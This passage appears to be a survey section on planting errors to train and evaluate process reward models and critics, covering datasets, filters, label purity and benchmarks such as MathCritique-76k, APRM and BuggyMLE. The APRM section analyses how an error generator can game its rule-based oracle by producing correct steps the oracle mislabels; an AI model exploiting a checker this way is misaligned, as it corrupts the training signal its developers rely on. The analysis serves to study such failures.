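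Reading ahead can also require much more computation. When GPRM judges finished solutions, the later steps add about 10% to the number of tokens it processes. GPRM can also guide a solver by choosing among eight candidates for each next step, but the solver must then complete every candidate before GPRM can judge it. This adds 72%. On six sets of problems, this search solved 55.0% on average, compared with 49.4% for a search guided by R-PRM. Without the later steps, GPRM's search solved 48.6%, so its lead depends on the extra computation. When the critics chose among eight finished solutions instead, GPRM-4B led R-PRM by only half a point.

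Although GPRM was trained only on mathematics, it also transferred to finding the first critical error in the records of software agents. The 4-billion-parameter version found it in 47% of cases and the larger one in 54%, compared with 45% for AgentDebug, a method based on GPT-4.1.

### VersaPRM: plausible wrong steps in law, biology and history

Outside mathematics, many errors concern facts and interpretation, and worked solutions are harder to find. In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a PRM for 14 subjects, including law, biology and history, using multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. They relied mainly on natural errors. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 solutions to each question, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, given the right answer, looked for the first bad step. The researchers discarded everything after that step. This produced 36,935 solutions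 labelled as correct and 47,163 with a marked error.

They then planted errors in the correct solutions. The prompt casts Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as a "highly knowledgeable philosopher" and asks how the reasoning could naturally go wrong. The model sees the complete solution, chooses a step, and writes a false replacement in the same style that does serious damage to the argument but still looks believable. It must also explain the error. There are five types:

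- The step contradicts earlier steps.
- It introduces something irrelevant.
- It states a false fact.
- It makes a false assumption about the question.
- It misreads information in the question.

Each prompt offers two randomly chosen error types, and the model picks the one that suits the solution better. Like the random suggestions in SWE-smith's prompt, this is a reasonable way to keep the model from always inserting the same type of error. FG-PRM fixes the type first and then looks for a step where it can be inserted, which gives tighter control over the mix of error types but may put an error where no solver would make it.

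The method produced 73,829 false steps, about two for each correct solution, outnumbering the natural errors. Adding them to the training data brought no significant improvement, and Zeng and colleagues left them out of the main method. They report some benefit in subjects far from mathematics, but only when the critic's scores were used to weight a vote among many solutions.

VersaPRM worked well when trained on natural errors alone. With 16 solutions per question, a vote weighted by its scores gave the right answer 61.2% of the time, compared with 57.2% for a plain majority vote. In law, the gain was almost eight percentage points. The planted steps may have added little because VersaPRM's training set already contained many natural errors, whereas all the errors in FG-PRM's training set were planted.

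Label quality is another possible reason. Zeng and colleagues manually checked 30 solutions that the labelling model had called correct and agreed with 83% of those labels. About one in six of the "correct" solutions may therefore have contained an error before anyone planted one. If the planted error came after the natural one, the critic would learn to accept the natural error and reject the planted one.

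Error types are also useful without injected errors. In *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards*, Pala, Sharma and colleagues (2025) trained a PRM to detect errors separately from estimating how good a step is, using extra labels on existing solutions, including those in PRM800K. They report better error detection with less training data. This approach keeps the detailed labels that Li and colleagues wanted without inventing errors to fit them, but a person or model must first find the natural errors.

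## MathCritique-76k: planted mistakes turned into written critiques

A score can show that step 4 is wrong, but a written critique can also explain how to fix it. The writer must first find the error, unless they already know where it is. Xi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning via Critique Models with Test-Time and Training-Time Supervision*, relied on this to build AutoMathCritique, a program that collects flawed solutions to mathematics problems and has a language model explain what is wrong with them. Its dataset, MathCritique-76k, contains 76,321 solutions with critiques, about five for each of the 14,973 training problems in GSM8K and MATH.

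### Where the flawed solutions come from

AutoMathCritique gets most of its flawed solutions from Llama3-8B, using three strategies:

- Sampling: the model attempts a problem repeatedly until it gets it wrong. The errors are natural, and nobody knows where they are.
- Resampling: the program keeps a correct solution up to some step and has the model write the rest with more randomness. If the new solution is still right, the program picks a different step and raises the randomness further.
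- Insertion: the model writes a correct solution and then follows an instruction to put a mistake into it. The prompt lists common reasoning errors and includes examples that name the step and the type of error. The model then continues from the false step to a final answer. If the result isn't flawed, the program tries again, up to 16 times.

Only insertion plants errors. It also carries them forward through the rest of the solution, as GPRM's teacher model later did.

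GPT-4o writes the critiques. It either reads the whole solution to find the first error or checks one step at a time until it reaches one. It gets more help with some solutions than with others.

| Type of solution | What GPT-4o sees besides the question and solution |
|---|---|
| Flawed, from sampling | A correct solution |
| Flawed, from resampling | A correct solution and the likely starting point of the error |
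| Flawed, from insertion | The exact place of the mistake and a description of it |
| Correct | Nothing |

With an inserted mistake, GPT-4o only has to explain an error that the program has already pointed out. The trained critic gets no such help. If x is the question, y the solution and c the critique, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\log \pi_\phi(c \mid x, y)$$

where π_φ is the probability the critic gives to the critique. GPT-4o wrote c with a hint in view, but the hint doesn't appear in the formula, so the critic has to learn to find the error itself.

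For correct solutions, the program keeps the critique only if GPT-4o labels every step correct. If GPT-4o labels a step wrong, the label may be mistaken or the solution may have reached the right answer by bad reasoning. The program discards the example in either case.

Xi and colleagues don't report how many of the 76,321 examples contain an inserted mistake, and they didn't train a critic without those examples. Their results therefore can't show whether inserting mistakes helped.

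### From a correct solution to a training pair

One example in the paper asks for how many positive integers x the sum x² + 4x + 4 is less than 20. The flawed solution contains the inequality (x + 2)² < 16. The paper doesn't say which strategy produced this error, but insertion would work like this:

1. Llama3-8B writes a correct solution. It factors the sum to get (x + 2)² < 20, which holds for x = 1 and x = 2, so the answer is 2.
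2. It then changes the inequality in step 2 to (x + 2)² < 16 and continues. Only x = 1 now qualifies, so the answer becomes 1.
3. GPT-4o receives the question, the flawed solution and a note that step 2 has 16 in place of 20. It approves step 1 and marks step 2 "Wrong". It explains that the factoring is right but the inequality should be (x + 2)² < 20, and adds that the correct count is 2.
4. Llama3-8B revises the flawed solution ten times with the critique in view. The program keeps the critique if at least four revisions reach the right answer.
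5. The question and the flawed solution become the critic's input, and the critique becomes the text it learns to write. The note and the correct solution are no longer part of the example.

The flawed solution in the paper ends with the answer 5. That doesn't follow from (x + 2)² < 16 either, so the solution must contain a second mistake, which the critique doesn't explain because GPT-4o stops at the first error. IEEE DataPort's *MathCritique-76k* page has the finished pairs as conversations, a common format for fine-tuning.

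### What the filter removes

The filter in step 4 is meant to remove critiques that are wrong or too vague to help. Requiring more than 30% of the revisions to succeed is stricter than requiring a single success, which a solver could achieve by luck. Crowdworkers checked five random samples of 100 examples and judged 1.2% of them low quality.

A bad critique can still pass the filter. The critique in the example gives away the answer, so the solver could copy the answer without correcting its reasoning. On an easy problem, the solver might solve the problem again without using the critique. Xi and colleagues note that the filter reduces this risk, but they use a fixed threshold and don't compare the revisions with ones made without a critique. This matters because Llama3-8B was already quite accurate on the training problems.

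The filter may also discard good critiques of problems that are too hard for the solver. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a related filter in its SCRIT system. That filter accepted 91.8% of critiques for GSM8K problems but only 27.1% for Olympiad problems, although critiques of Olympiad solutions are probably worse to begin with.

### What the critic did for a solver

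Xi and colleagues trained two critics on MathCritique-76k, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. To test the critics, they trained a solver based on Llama3-8B to solve problems and revise its solutions in response to critiques. The table shows the solver's accuracy after one revision and two measures of the critics on MATH. "Verdicts" is how often the critic correctly judged whether a solution contained an error, and "helpfulness" is how well it helped the solver fix wrong solutions.

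| Critic | GSM8K accuracy | MATH accuracy | Verdicts, MATH | Helpfulness, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 17.2% | – | – |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 58.4% | 25.6% | 51.3% | 14.3% |
| Trained critic, 8B | 63.3% | 24.3% | 75.7% | 16.2% |
| Trained critic, 70B | 76.9% | 33.9% | 82.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 40.0% | 85.4% | 30.9% |

The 70B critic nearly doubled the solver's accuracy on MATH. But it is much larger than the solver and probably better at mathematics, and its critiques can include the correct answer. Without a comparison to a 70B model that lacks the critique training, we can't tell how much that training contributed.

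The 8B critic did a little worse than GPT-3.5-Turbo on MATH, even though its verdicts were better. If helpfulness is the share of wrong solutions that the solver went on to correct, the 8B critic should have raised accuracy from 17.2% to about 30.6%. Accuracy reached only 24.3%, so the solver must have changed more than a third of its correct solutions to wrong ones after reading the critiques.

Xi and colleagues sorted problems into five levels of difficulty by how many of 100 attempts the solver got right. The critic helped most on the hard problems and barely helped on the easy ones, where there was little left to correct. The researchers also paired a 3-billion-parameter critic with solvers of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. On GSM8K, the benefit almost disappeared for the larger solvers, but on MATH the critic clearly helped even the largest. Critics are therefore unlikely to help only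 because they know more than the solver.

Critiques also improved majority voting, in which the most common of the solver's five answers counted. Accuracy rose from 54.5% to 75.4% on GSM8K and from 15.6% to 30.7% on MATH. A critiqued answer requires a solution, a critique and a revision, but Xi and colleagues report that accuracy was still higher with critiques when the solver without a critic could use the same amount of computation.

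### The critic as a helper during training

A solver can improve by attempting training problems several times and learning from the attempts that reach the known answer. This tends to fill its training data with easy problems, because the solver rarely gets a hard one right. Xi and colleagues added a critic to this process. When an attempt failed, the critic commented on it and the solver revised it. They then added the correct revisions to the training data. The critic saw only attempts that were known to be wrong, so it couldn't lead the solver to change correct ones into wrong ones.

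The next table gives the solver's accuracy after three rounds of training with ten attempts per problem. The last two columns show the results with the 8B critic also used at test time.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH | GSM8K, critic at test time | MATH, critic at test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 54.8% | 17.2% | 63.3% | 24.3% |
| Self-improvement | 64.6% | 20.2% | 70.2% | 27.0% |
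| Self-improvement with a critic | 75.5% | 31.3% | 75.8% | 31.4% |

The critic added about 11 points on each benchmark, partly by using extra computation on failed attempts. Without that computation, accuracy was 70.1% on GSM8K and 27.9% on MATH.

After training with the critic, the solver gained almost nothing from the critic's help at test time. Xi and colleagues take this as a sign that the solver had absorbed the critic's abilities. Another possible explanation is that the critic couldn't detect the solver's remaining errors.

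### Critiques written with the answer in hand

Knowing about the mistake makes GPT-4o's critiques more accurate, but it also lets GPT-4o skip the search. In the example above, GPT-4o could mark step 2 "Wrong" before giving a reason because it had the note. The trained critic has to give its verdict at the same point without the note, before it has written down any check of the step. The explanation that follows describes the error but doesn't show how to find it, for example by comparing both sides of the inequality with those in step 1. A critic that imitates such critiques may learn to assert errors confidently without learning to find them.

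Tang and colleagues saw a related problem in SCRIT, where Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct writes critiques while seeing a correct solution and then trains on them without it. In some critiques, the model approved every intermediate step but rejected the final answer because it differed from the reference. To filter these out, SCRIT keeps a critique only if it includes a corrected solution that the model judges fully correct without seeing the reference. About half of the critiques passed. When Tang and colleagues left out this check, the critic's F1 for locating errors fell from 40.2 to 37.2. These F1 scores aren't comparable with the usual ProcessBench scores, because the critic must also correct the solution and its error location may be off by one step.

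Hiding the reference solution from the critique writer didn't work well either, because the model tended to approve wrong solutions. Tang and colleagues compared both approaches with a third, in which the model planted errors in correct solutions and then critiqued the flawed solutions. The table shows how each critic performed after training on up to 170,000 examples. Correction accuracy is how often the critic's own corrected solution reached the right answer.

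| Training critiques | Correction accuracy | F1 for locating errors |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 53.0% | 37.8 |
| Written without a reference solution | 55.1% | 38.7 |
| Written with a reference solution | 58.3% | 45.1 |
| Written about planted errors | 49.0% | Unstable |

Training on planted errors made the model worse at correcting solutions than it was before training. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the errors being simple and repetitive, mostly basic arithmetic mistakes and confused variables. Their result is the closest available substitute for the ablation missing from the MathCritique-76k paper, but their method differs from AutoMathCritique, which guides the planting with a list of error types and examples, mixes the planted errors with natural ones, and uses a stronger model to write the critiques.

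*Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory* (2025) reports that critics sometimes stick to their own wrong understanding even after seeing the correct answer. To counter this, the paper has the critic restate the answer and give its verdict before explaining. This may make the critique more accurate, but a model trained to imitate it would again have to give the verdict first.

### Rewards in place of imitation

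Shallow critiques can have causes other than hindsight. In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) trained a critic based on Qwen2.5-14B to imitate about 10,000 critiques from a stronger model, selected for correct verdicts. They planted no errors. On solutions to AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition, the critic's verdicts were right 80.6% of the time, up from 51.8% before training. Yet its critiques raised the solver's accuracy only from 14.4% to 15.0%. Many of the critiques were vague, and some reached the right verdict by faulty reasoning.

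They then used reinforcement learning, with the reward

$$R = R_j + \lambda R_r$$

R_j is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. R_r is the share of eight revisions that reach the right answer, and it counts only if the critic has correctly rejected a wrong solution. With λ = 1, a critic that correctly rejects a wrong solution and enables three successful revisions scores 1 + 3/8 = 1.375. AutoMathCritique uses revisions to select another model's critiques, whereas RefCritic uses them to improve the critic's own critiques.

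Rewarding verdicts alone raised the solver's accuracy to 18.5%, and adding a reward for revisions raised it to 21.2%. Continuing with verdict rewards alone for the same number of steps gave 19.6%, so the revision reward accounts for 1.6 points. The critiques grew from about 500 to 3,500 tokens, which gave the critic much more room to check its work. A second version, built on a model already trained to reason at length, scored 77.1 on ProcessBench without step labels, compared with 68.8 for that model before this training.

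Xi, who led the MathCritique-76k paper, also moved to reinforcement learning. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) avoids relying on a stronger model to write critiques, partly because the solutions and critiques in such data often differ from what the learner itself produces. Rewarding only the solver's revisions made critics either too reluctant or too eager to object, so the method rewards correct verdicts first and adds the reward for revisions later.

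| Critic (Qwen2.5-7B) | Solver on MATH | Solver on AQuA | Verdicts on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 63.4% | – |
| Imitation | 51.8% | 59.5% | 67.6% |
| Critique-RL | 58.4% | 65.8% | 85.2% |

On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, the imitation critic did more harm than good. Both RefCritic and Critique-RL learned from the solver's natural errors, so the improvement over imitation doesn't depend on planted errors.

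Developers still use the known answer when they produce critiques. *Critique to Verify* (2025) gives a small model the correct solution because a critic can't learn why a solution fails from a label of "right" or "wrong". *Double-Checker* (2025) uses different prompts for answers known to be right and those known to be wrong. *DeepCritic* (2025) tries to make the training critiques less superficial by merging each one with a second, deeper critique of the same step.

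Reinforcement learning doesn't always produce a useful judge of finished work. In *Critique-Coder* (2025), a coding model trained this way wrote ten programs per problem and critiqued each one 64 times, but choosing the program with the most favourable critiques brought no improvement. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes models that recover from mistakes injected into their reasoning and reach the right answer without mentioning the error. A model may therefore detect mistakes it doesn't report, and training it on written critiques could help it express an ability it already has.

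## How to confirm that a planted error is an error

Anyone who injects errors automatically has to confirm that each edit introduced an error and that the error is at the recorded location. Tests do this fairly well for ordinary programs, but mathematics, written proofs and machine-learning code need other checks.

### How a label can be false

In the pencil problem, Mia buys 4 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 9. The correct solution has three steps: 4 × 12 = 48, 48 − 9 = 39, and "The answer is 39". If a language model plants an error in one of these steps, the label can be false in four ways.

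| What went wrong | Example | What the critic learns |
|---|---|---|
| The edit changed nothing that matters | Step 2 becomes "48 − 9 = 40 − 1 = 39", and the record calls it wrong | To reject a correct step |
| The "correct" source was already wrong | Step 1 of the source reads "Mia buys 12 boxes of 4 pencils, so she has 48", and the model plants its error in step 2 | To accept a misreading of the question |
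| A second error slipped in | Step 2 becomes "48 − 9 = 41" as intended, but the model then writes "The answer is 14" | To overlook the second error |
| The error lies at another step | The record names step 3, but the model also changed step 2 to "She gives away 6 pencils, so she has 42" | To accept the wrong step and blame the one after it |

An error already in the source solution is harder to notice than a harmless edit, because a solution based on a misreading of the question can still reach the correct answer. In VersaPRM's data, about one in six of the approved solutions may have been flawed. This second error doesn't matter if it comes after the planted one and the label gives only the first wrong step, but it makes a written critique or a set of labels for every step inaccurate.

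The record of what was changed is less reliable in long documents. For *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5 plant errors in machine-learning papers, each meant to undermine one of the paper's main claims. They chose papers accepted at a leading conference to reduce the risk that the source was already wrong, though peer review can't rule that out. A program then looked for the passages that the models had listed as replaced. It found no close match for 12% of the Gemini errors and 21% of the GPT 5 errors that had reached this stage. An edit can also make other passages wrong. Changing the description of an algorithm's goal, for example, can make a later statement about its running time false. The researchers therefore had a model list every affected passage and accepted any of them as the right location.

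### What each check can miss

| Check | False errors it can let through | Real errors it can discard |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | Correct steps followed by an unrelated mistake | Wrong steps that don't change the answer |
| Execution | Changes that break only an outdated test or shift a noisy score | Bugs that the tests or the score don't reach |
| Judge model | Unusual but valid steps | Errors too subtle for the judge to see |
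| Human audit | Edits that look wrong once someone has described them as errors | Errors outside the annotator's expertise |

Running the code gives the strongest evidence because the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Solvers and proof assistants can do the same for some mathematics, once someone has translated it into a formal language. A judge model can assess any kind of text, but if the same model planted the error, it may repeat mistakes it made when planting it. People are usually too slow to check every example, so they mostly audit a sample to estimate how many false labels remain.

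A wrong step doesn't always change the final answer. Juneja and colleagues give an example that uses the function f(x) = x/(1 + x²). The problem is to determine whether f(a) + f(b) + f(c) can exceed 3/2 when a, b and c are positive numbers that add up to 3. The solver calls f concave, meaning that its graph bends downwards, and uses Jensen's inequality, a theorem about concave functions, to conclude that the sum can't exceed 3/2. But the graph bends downwards only up to x = √3, and one of the three numbers can be almost 3. The step is therefore invalid, but the conclusion is still true because f(x) is never more than 1/2. If someone had planted this error, a filter that required a changed answer would have discarded it. Errors that leave the answer unchanged are common in solutions to Olympiad problems.

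A changed answer doesn't prove that the recorded step is wrong. Suppose the model makes the harmless edit "48 − 9 = 40 − 1 = 39" in step 2 and then writes "The answer is 36" in step 3. A filter that checks only whether the answer changed will keep this example, but the label will place the error in step 2 instead of step 3. A changed answer shows that there is an error somewhere only if the original answer was right and the script treats equivalent answers, such as 0.25 and 1/4, as the same.

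### How much a filter improves the data

The purity of a dataset is the share of its planted errors that are real. Let s be the share of injections that succeed, k the share of real errors that a filter keeps, and m the share of false errors that it keeps by mistake. Then

$$\text{purity}=\frac{s\,k}{s\,k+(1-s)\,m}$$

Suppose that the filter keeps 95% of real errors and 20% of false ones. The table shows the result for 1,000 injections.

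| Injections that succeed | Real errors kept | False errors kept | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 855 | 20 | 97.7% |
| 50% | 475 | 100 | 82.6% |

After the same filter, the share of false labels is more than seven times as large in the second dataset. The filter multiplies the ratio of real to false errors by k/m, here 4.75, so the result depends heavily on the starting ratio. To reach 97.7% purity from a success rate of 50%, the filter could keep only about 2% of the false errors. A second filter of the same quality would raise purity from 82.6% to 95.8% if the two made independent mistakes. The mistakes of two judge models probably aren't independent, because a step that confuses one is likely to confuse the other.

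The values of k and m are unknown until someone audits the data, and a filter may catch much less than its description suggests. In FLAWS, a fresh copy of the model that planted each error checked whether the error merely pointed out a limitation the paper already had, or was openly described as an error in the text. This check removed 17 of Gemini's 4,025 errors and 49 of GPT 5's 9,154, less than 1% in each case. People later examined 59 finished errors from each model and judged 53 of Gemini's and 57 of GPT 5's valid. Some of the invalid ones pointed out existing limitations, which the filter was designed to catch.

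Another FLAWS filter probably lowered purity. To remove easy errors, the researchers told the model that a paper contained a planted error and discarded the error if the model found it. About half of the errors survived. An edit that introduced no real error would usually survive, because the model could find it only by guessing which passage had been edited. If a filter keeps half of the real errors and all of the false ones, it lowers purity from 95% to about 90%, so anyone who selects for difficulty should check validity again afterwards.

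The human audit also has limits. The difference between 53 and 57 out of 59 could be due to chance. Two annotators each labelled the errors in a random 29 of the 59 papers, and they accepted all 29 of Gemini's. If six of the 59 were really invalid, a random 29 would include none of them only about 1% of the time, so the annotators may not have applied the same standard throughout.

### APRM: a generator that can exploit its checker

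Juneja and colleagues can't stop to audit the planted errors, because their system, APRM, plants new ones throughout training. A generator rewrites one correct step from a MATH solution, and a PRM judges the result. Both start from Llama-3.1-8B and take turns learning, five updates at a time. Half of the steps that the PRM trains on are original correct ones, and the rest come from current and earlier versions of the generator.

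A program called the oracle, which doesn't use a language model, decides whether a rewritten step is wrong. It requires the new step to resemble the original in length, wording and meaning without being identical. It then compares the formulas, numerical values, named entities and order of operations in the two steps. It also looks for illegal operations, inconsistent units and theorems applied where they don't hold. The paper doesn't explain how a program could detect a misapplied theorem, and it gives no error rate for the oracle.

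The rewards depend on the oracle's label, which may differ from the truth.

| The step is really | Oracle's label | PRM's verdict | Generator's reward | PRM's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Correct | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 0 | +1 |
| Correct | Correct | Correct | −1 | +1 |
| Correct | Correct | Wrong | −1 | −1 |
| Correct | Wrong | Correct | +1 | −1 |
| Correct | Wrong | Wrong | 0 | +1 |
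| Wrong | Correct | Correct | −1 | +1 |
| Wrong | Correct | Wrong | −1 | −1 |

If the oracle labels a correct step "wrong", the PRM loses a point for judging it correct, and the generator gains one. For example, the step "She gives away 9 pencils, so 9/48 of them are gone" is true, but a numerical comparison could mark it wrong because its value differs from the 39 in the original step.

A generator can learn to produce such cases. Suppose the PRM catches 90% of real errors and accepts 90% of correct steps. A real error then earns the generator 0.1 on average. A correct step that the oracle mislabels with probability q earns 0.9q − (1 − q), which is more than 0.1 if q is above about 0.58. The penalty of −1 therefore discourages reliance on occasional oracle mistakes, but not the use of a kind of step that the oracle usually gets wrong. This incentive grows as the PRM improves, because real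 errors then earn less. BugLab's selector had a similar incentive to plant harmless rewrites, with no penalty for doing so.

The oracle can also make the opposite mistake and accept a wrong step. The generator then loses a point for a real error and learns to avoid that kind of error, which leaves gaps in what the PRM learns. This might explain why APRM missed the misuse of Jensen's inequality and of another theorem applied outside its conditions. Juneja and colleagues suspect that the generator is too small to produce such errors. But if the oracle didn't recognise them, even a capable generator would have learned not to make them. The paper's proof that an idealised version of the game converges doesn't address this problem, because the oracle's labels define the game.

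Some evidence suggests that the labels are mostly sound. In one problem, a die has the faces 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. If the first roll is odd, all odd faces double, and if it is even, all even faces halve. The solver must find the probability that the second roll is a 2. Early in training, the generator miscounted the odd faces. Later, it made a realistic and fairly subtle error. It correctly found probabilities of 2/6 after an odd roll and 1/6 after an even one, but took their plain average, 1/4, instead of weighting them by the 1/3 chance of an odd roll and the 2/3 chance of an even one, which gives 2/9. The PRM also agreed better with human labels on part of PRM800K than the other PRMs in the comparison did.

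In the main test, each process reward model (PRM) guided a solver that could try up to five versions of each step. The strongest competing method was ReST-MCTS, which trains a PRM on labels from a tree search. Several of the paper's averages differ from the simple means of the five benchmark scores in the same row.

| Solver | ReST-MCTS, printed | ReST-MCTS, row mean | APRM, printed | APRM, row mean |
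|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.7 | 80.7 | 83.0 | 83.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 82.3 | 80.3 | 85.0 | 83.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 72.6 | 79.9 | 85.2 | 81.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 56.9 | 51.0 | 58.6 | 52.9 |

The paper claims an average gain of 3.4 points over ReST-MCTS, but the row means give 2.3. The row means also undermine the claim that ReST-MCTS does badly with Gemma-3-27B, which depends on the printed figure of 72.6. APRM's gain comes from benchmarks other than the one it trained on. It averages about 5 points more than ReST-MCTS on OlympiadBench and 3 more on JEEBench, a set of Indian engineering entrance problems, but about 1 point less on MATH500. This fits the idea that varied errors help a PRM generalise, although no experiment varied the quality of the oracle.

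### BuggyMLE: testing every change separately

A program that trains a machine-learning model may run without raising an error and still produce a poor model, so pass-or-fail tests miss many of its bugs. *BuggyMLE* (Wu, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures how much each bug lowers the model's score. An agent changes a working project in several places. The changed project is accepted if it crashes or if its score falls by more than three standard deviations of the normal variation between runs. If nobody has measured that variation, the score must fall by at least 10%.

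This check tests all the changes together, so one serious bug could make the whole set pass even if many of the other edits are harmless. To separate the bugs from the harmless edits, an agent undoes the changes in order of expected importance until the score recovers. It then applies each change alone to the original project and measures the effect. Changes with a measured effect go on the list of bugs, and the harmless ones are called decoys.

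The second measurement proved necessary because 97 of the 364 changes (27%) in the original benchmark's 22 projects made no material difference to the test score. Filtering removed nearly all such changes from the easier versions. In the hardest version, which has 23 to 60 bugs per project, 1,042 of 1,068 changes (97.6%) did harm on their own.

Whether a planted change is labeled an error depends on which score one measures. The program computes the validation score itself, while the test score comes from data it can't see. In one project, a shifted label index left the validation score at 0.953 but reduced the test score to 0.017, so a check based on validation alone would have discarded this bug. Of the 97 changes labeled harmless, 94 affected at most the validation score. Wu and colleagues count them as decoys, but a programmer would want to know if the validation score was wrong, so a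 critic shouldn't learn to accept all such changes.

A lower score doesn't always indicate a coding mistake either. Some of the most realistic bugs are poor modelling choices, such as discarding too many negative examples. These choices may lower the score on one dataset and raise it on another, and a critic that only reads the code has little chance of telling which will happen. Testing changes one at a time can also miss two edits that do harm only when combined.

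Undoing all the recorded changes restored the original score to within 0.007% in all 22 projects, so it is unlikely that any harmful change went unrecorded. The original code may still have contained bugs. After Claude Opus 5.5 repaired the versions with a single bug, they ranked higher on average than the originals in the competitions the projects came from (57th percentile compared with 49th), and fixes to undetected bugs in the original code may explain some of that improvement.

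Wu and colleagues also found that restoring a project's score doesn't prove that its bugs were fixed. In projects with ten changed blocks of code, Claude Opus 5 restored the original score in 69% of runs but fixed the verified bugs in only 53%. The benchmark therefore uses a judge model to inspect every bug site, with the recorded changes as a guide.

### Proof errors matched to a marking scheme

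*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) checks planted errors against the competition's marking scheme, which lists how many of the seven points each part of a proof earns. Each planted error should make the proof lose specific points, so graders can check whether it does. The marking scheme is useful because a written proof has no score to measure and often no final answer to compare.

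People made the first 48 flawed proofs from reference solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They chose a target grade at random and inserted errors to match, deducting more for flaws in fundamental steps. Two annotators gave identical grades to 58% of the proofs and were within one point on 85%, so the "true" grade of a flawed proof is somewhat uncertain even for experts.

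A pipeline called TROJAN automates the method with Claude Opus 4.6. The model receives the reference solution, the marking scheme and a target score for each criterion, then plants errors to match. It then uses a separate prompt to check whether the errors deserve the intended deductions, and revises the proof. The loop stops when the model has approved the proof twice in a row, or after five rounds.

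Experts audited 50 of these proofs. Their grades matched the intended grades exactly in 67% of cases and were within one point in about 83%. The experts never differed from each other by more than one point, so the remaining 17% or so is a reasonable estimate of the share of intended grades that are clearly wrong. The audit compared only total grades, so it could miss a proof that lost the right number of points for the wrong reason.

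Ospanov and colleagues had chosen the two approvals and five rounds after experts graded ten proofs from each of 13 settings. The winning setting had a typical error (root mean square) of 0.71 points in that test and 1.20 in the larger audit. Picking the best of many settings from such small samples makes the winner look better than it is, because part of its score is luck. Longer loops did no better, so more self-criticism by the same model isn't a reliable substitute for an outside check.

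Training on the planted errors helped mainly when the grader could consult the reference solution and marking scheme. With those aids, agreement rose from 0.02 to 0.35 for a model with 9 billion parameters and from 0.36 to 0.47 for one with 27 billion. These figures are quadratic weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance, and large disagreements count more than small ones. Without the aids, both models were close to chance after training, at 0.07 and 0.06. The training data also included the 2025 Olympiad problems used in the human-made set, so some of the improvement may come from familiarity with those problems.

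### PRMBench's edited steps

False labels in a benchmark can distort comparisons between critics even if the training data is clean. *PRMBench* (2025) contains 6,216 solutions with 83,456 step labels, produced by language models and filtered by people. Pala and colleagues add that people manually verified a subset, but don't report what fraction failed. Without an audited error rate for the edited steps, readers can't tell how much of a critic's shortfall from a perfect score comes from false labels. Small leads, such as GPRM-14B's 0.7 points over GPRM-4B, deserve particular caution.

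Some of PRMBench's categories use a broader definition of an error than PRM800K does. PRMBench counts redundant steps as errors even if they are true, whereas PRM800K's labellers would have marked them "neutral". A critic trained on PRM800K's labels could therefore lose points on PRMBench for treating redundant steps as it was trained to.

PRMBench takes its solutions from PRM800K, where people had already labelled the steps. These labels should reduce the risk that a solution was wrong before the edit, but the shared source gives critics trained on PRM800K an advantage. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) excludes such critics from its PRMBench comparison. GPRM's second training stage used PRM800K, so its one-point gain on PRMBench in that stage may come partly from training on the benchmark's source data.

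## Using planted errors to train solvers to correct themselves

A solver can act as its own critic by detecting a wrong step and replacing it before continuing. Models usually learn to do this through reinforcement learning, which takes a lot of compute, so several groups have tried to teach it with planted errors. Their experiments are also relevant to ordinary critics, because a solver must detect a wrong step before it can deliberately repair it. Researchers can therefore train a solver on planted errors and test whether it detects natural ones.

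### A mistake, an admission and a repair

*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) takes its idea from self-driving cars. A car trained only to imitate good driving doesn't learn how to get back into its lane after drifting. Engineers solved this by randomly shifting the camera's position during training and teaching the car to steer back. Planting a wrong step in a calculation might similarly teach a language model to recover from its mistakes.

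They fine-tuned three small open models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B, to multiply four-digit numbers step by step and to solve 4×4 Sudoku puzzles in which some empty cell always has only one possible number. For each model and task, they trained one version on correct solutions alone and another on a mix in which 80% of the solutions were correct and 20% had one to four planted errors at random places.

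One solution, for 1234 × 5678, includes the addition 9872 + 86380 = 96252. To plant an error there, the program puts three steps in its place:

1. "Add 9872 + 86380 to get 106252", which contains a carrying error.
2. "Ah! I made a mistake."
3. "Add 9872 + 86380 to get 96252", the original step.

The model reads all three steps, but the loss leaves out the wrong one:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t} m_t \log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_{<t})$$

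Here w_t is the token at position t, and m_t is 0 for tokens in the wrong step and 1 for all others. Without this mask, training would also teach the model to write 106252.

Wu and colleagues based the planted errors on mistakes they had seen fine-tuned models make. In addition problems, half of the errors are wrong carries, and the rest either change one or two digits or add a small random number. In Sudoku, half are illegal moves, and the other half fill a cell that still had several possible numbers.

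### Noticing an error and repairing it

To measure noticing and repairing separately, the researchers cut a solution off just after its first wrong step and had the model continue. The model counted as noticing the error if it admitted the mistake next, and as repairing it if the step after that admission was correct. The wrong step came either from the planting program or from the version of the model trained only on correct solutions. The natural errors therefore came from a different version from the one tested, but the two probably fail in similar places.

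| Model and task | Planted errors noticed | Natural errors noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Gemma, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
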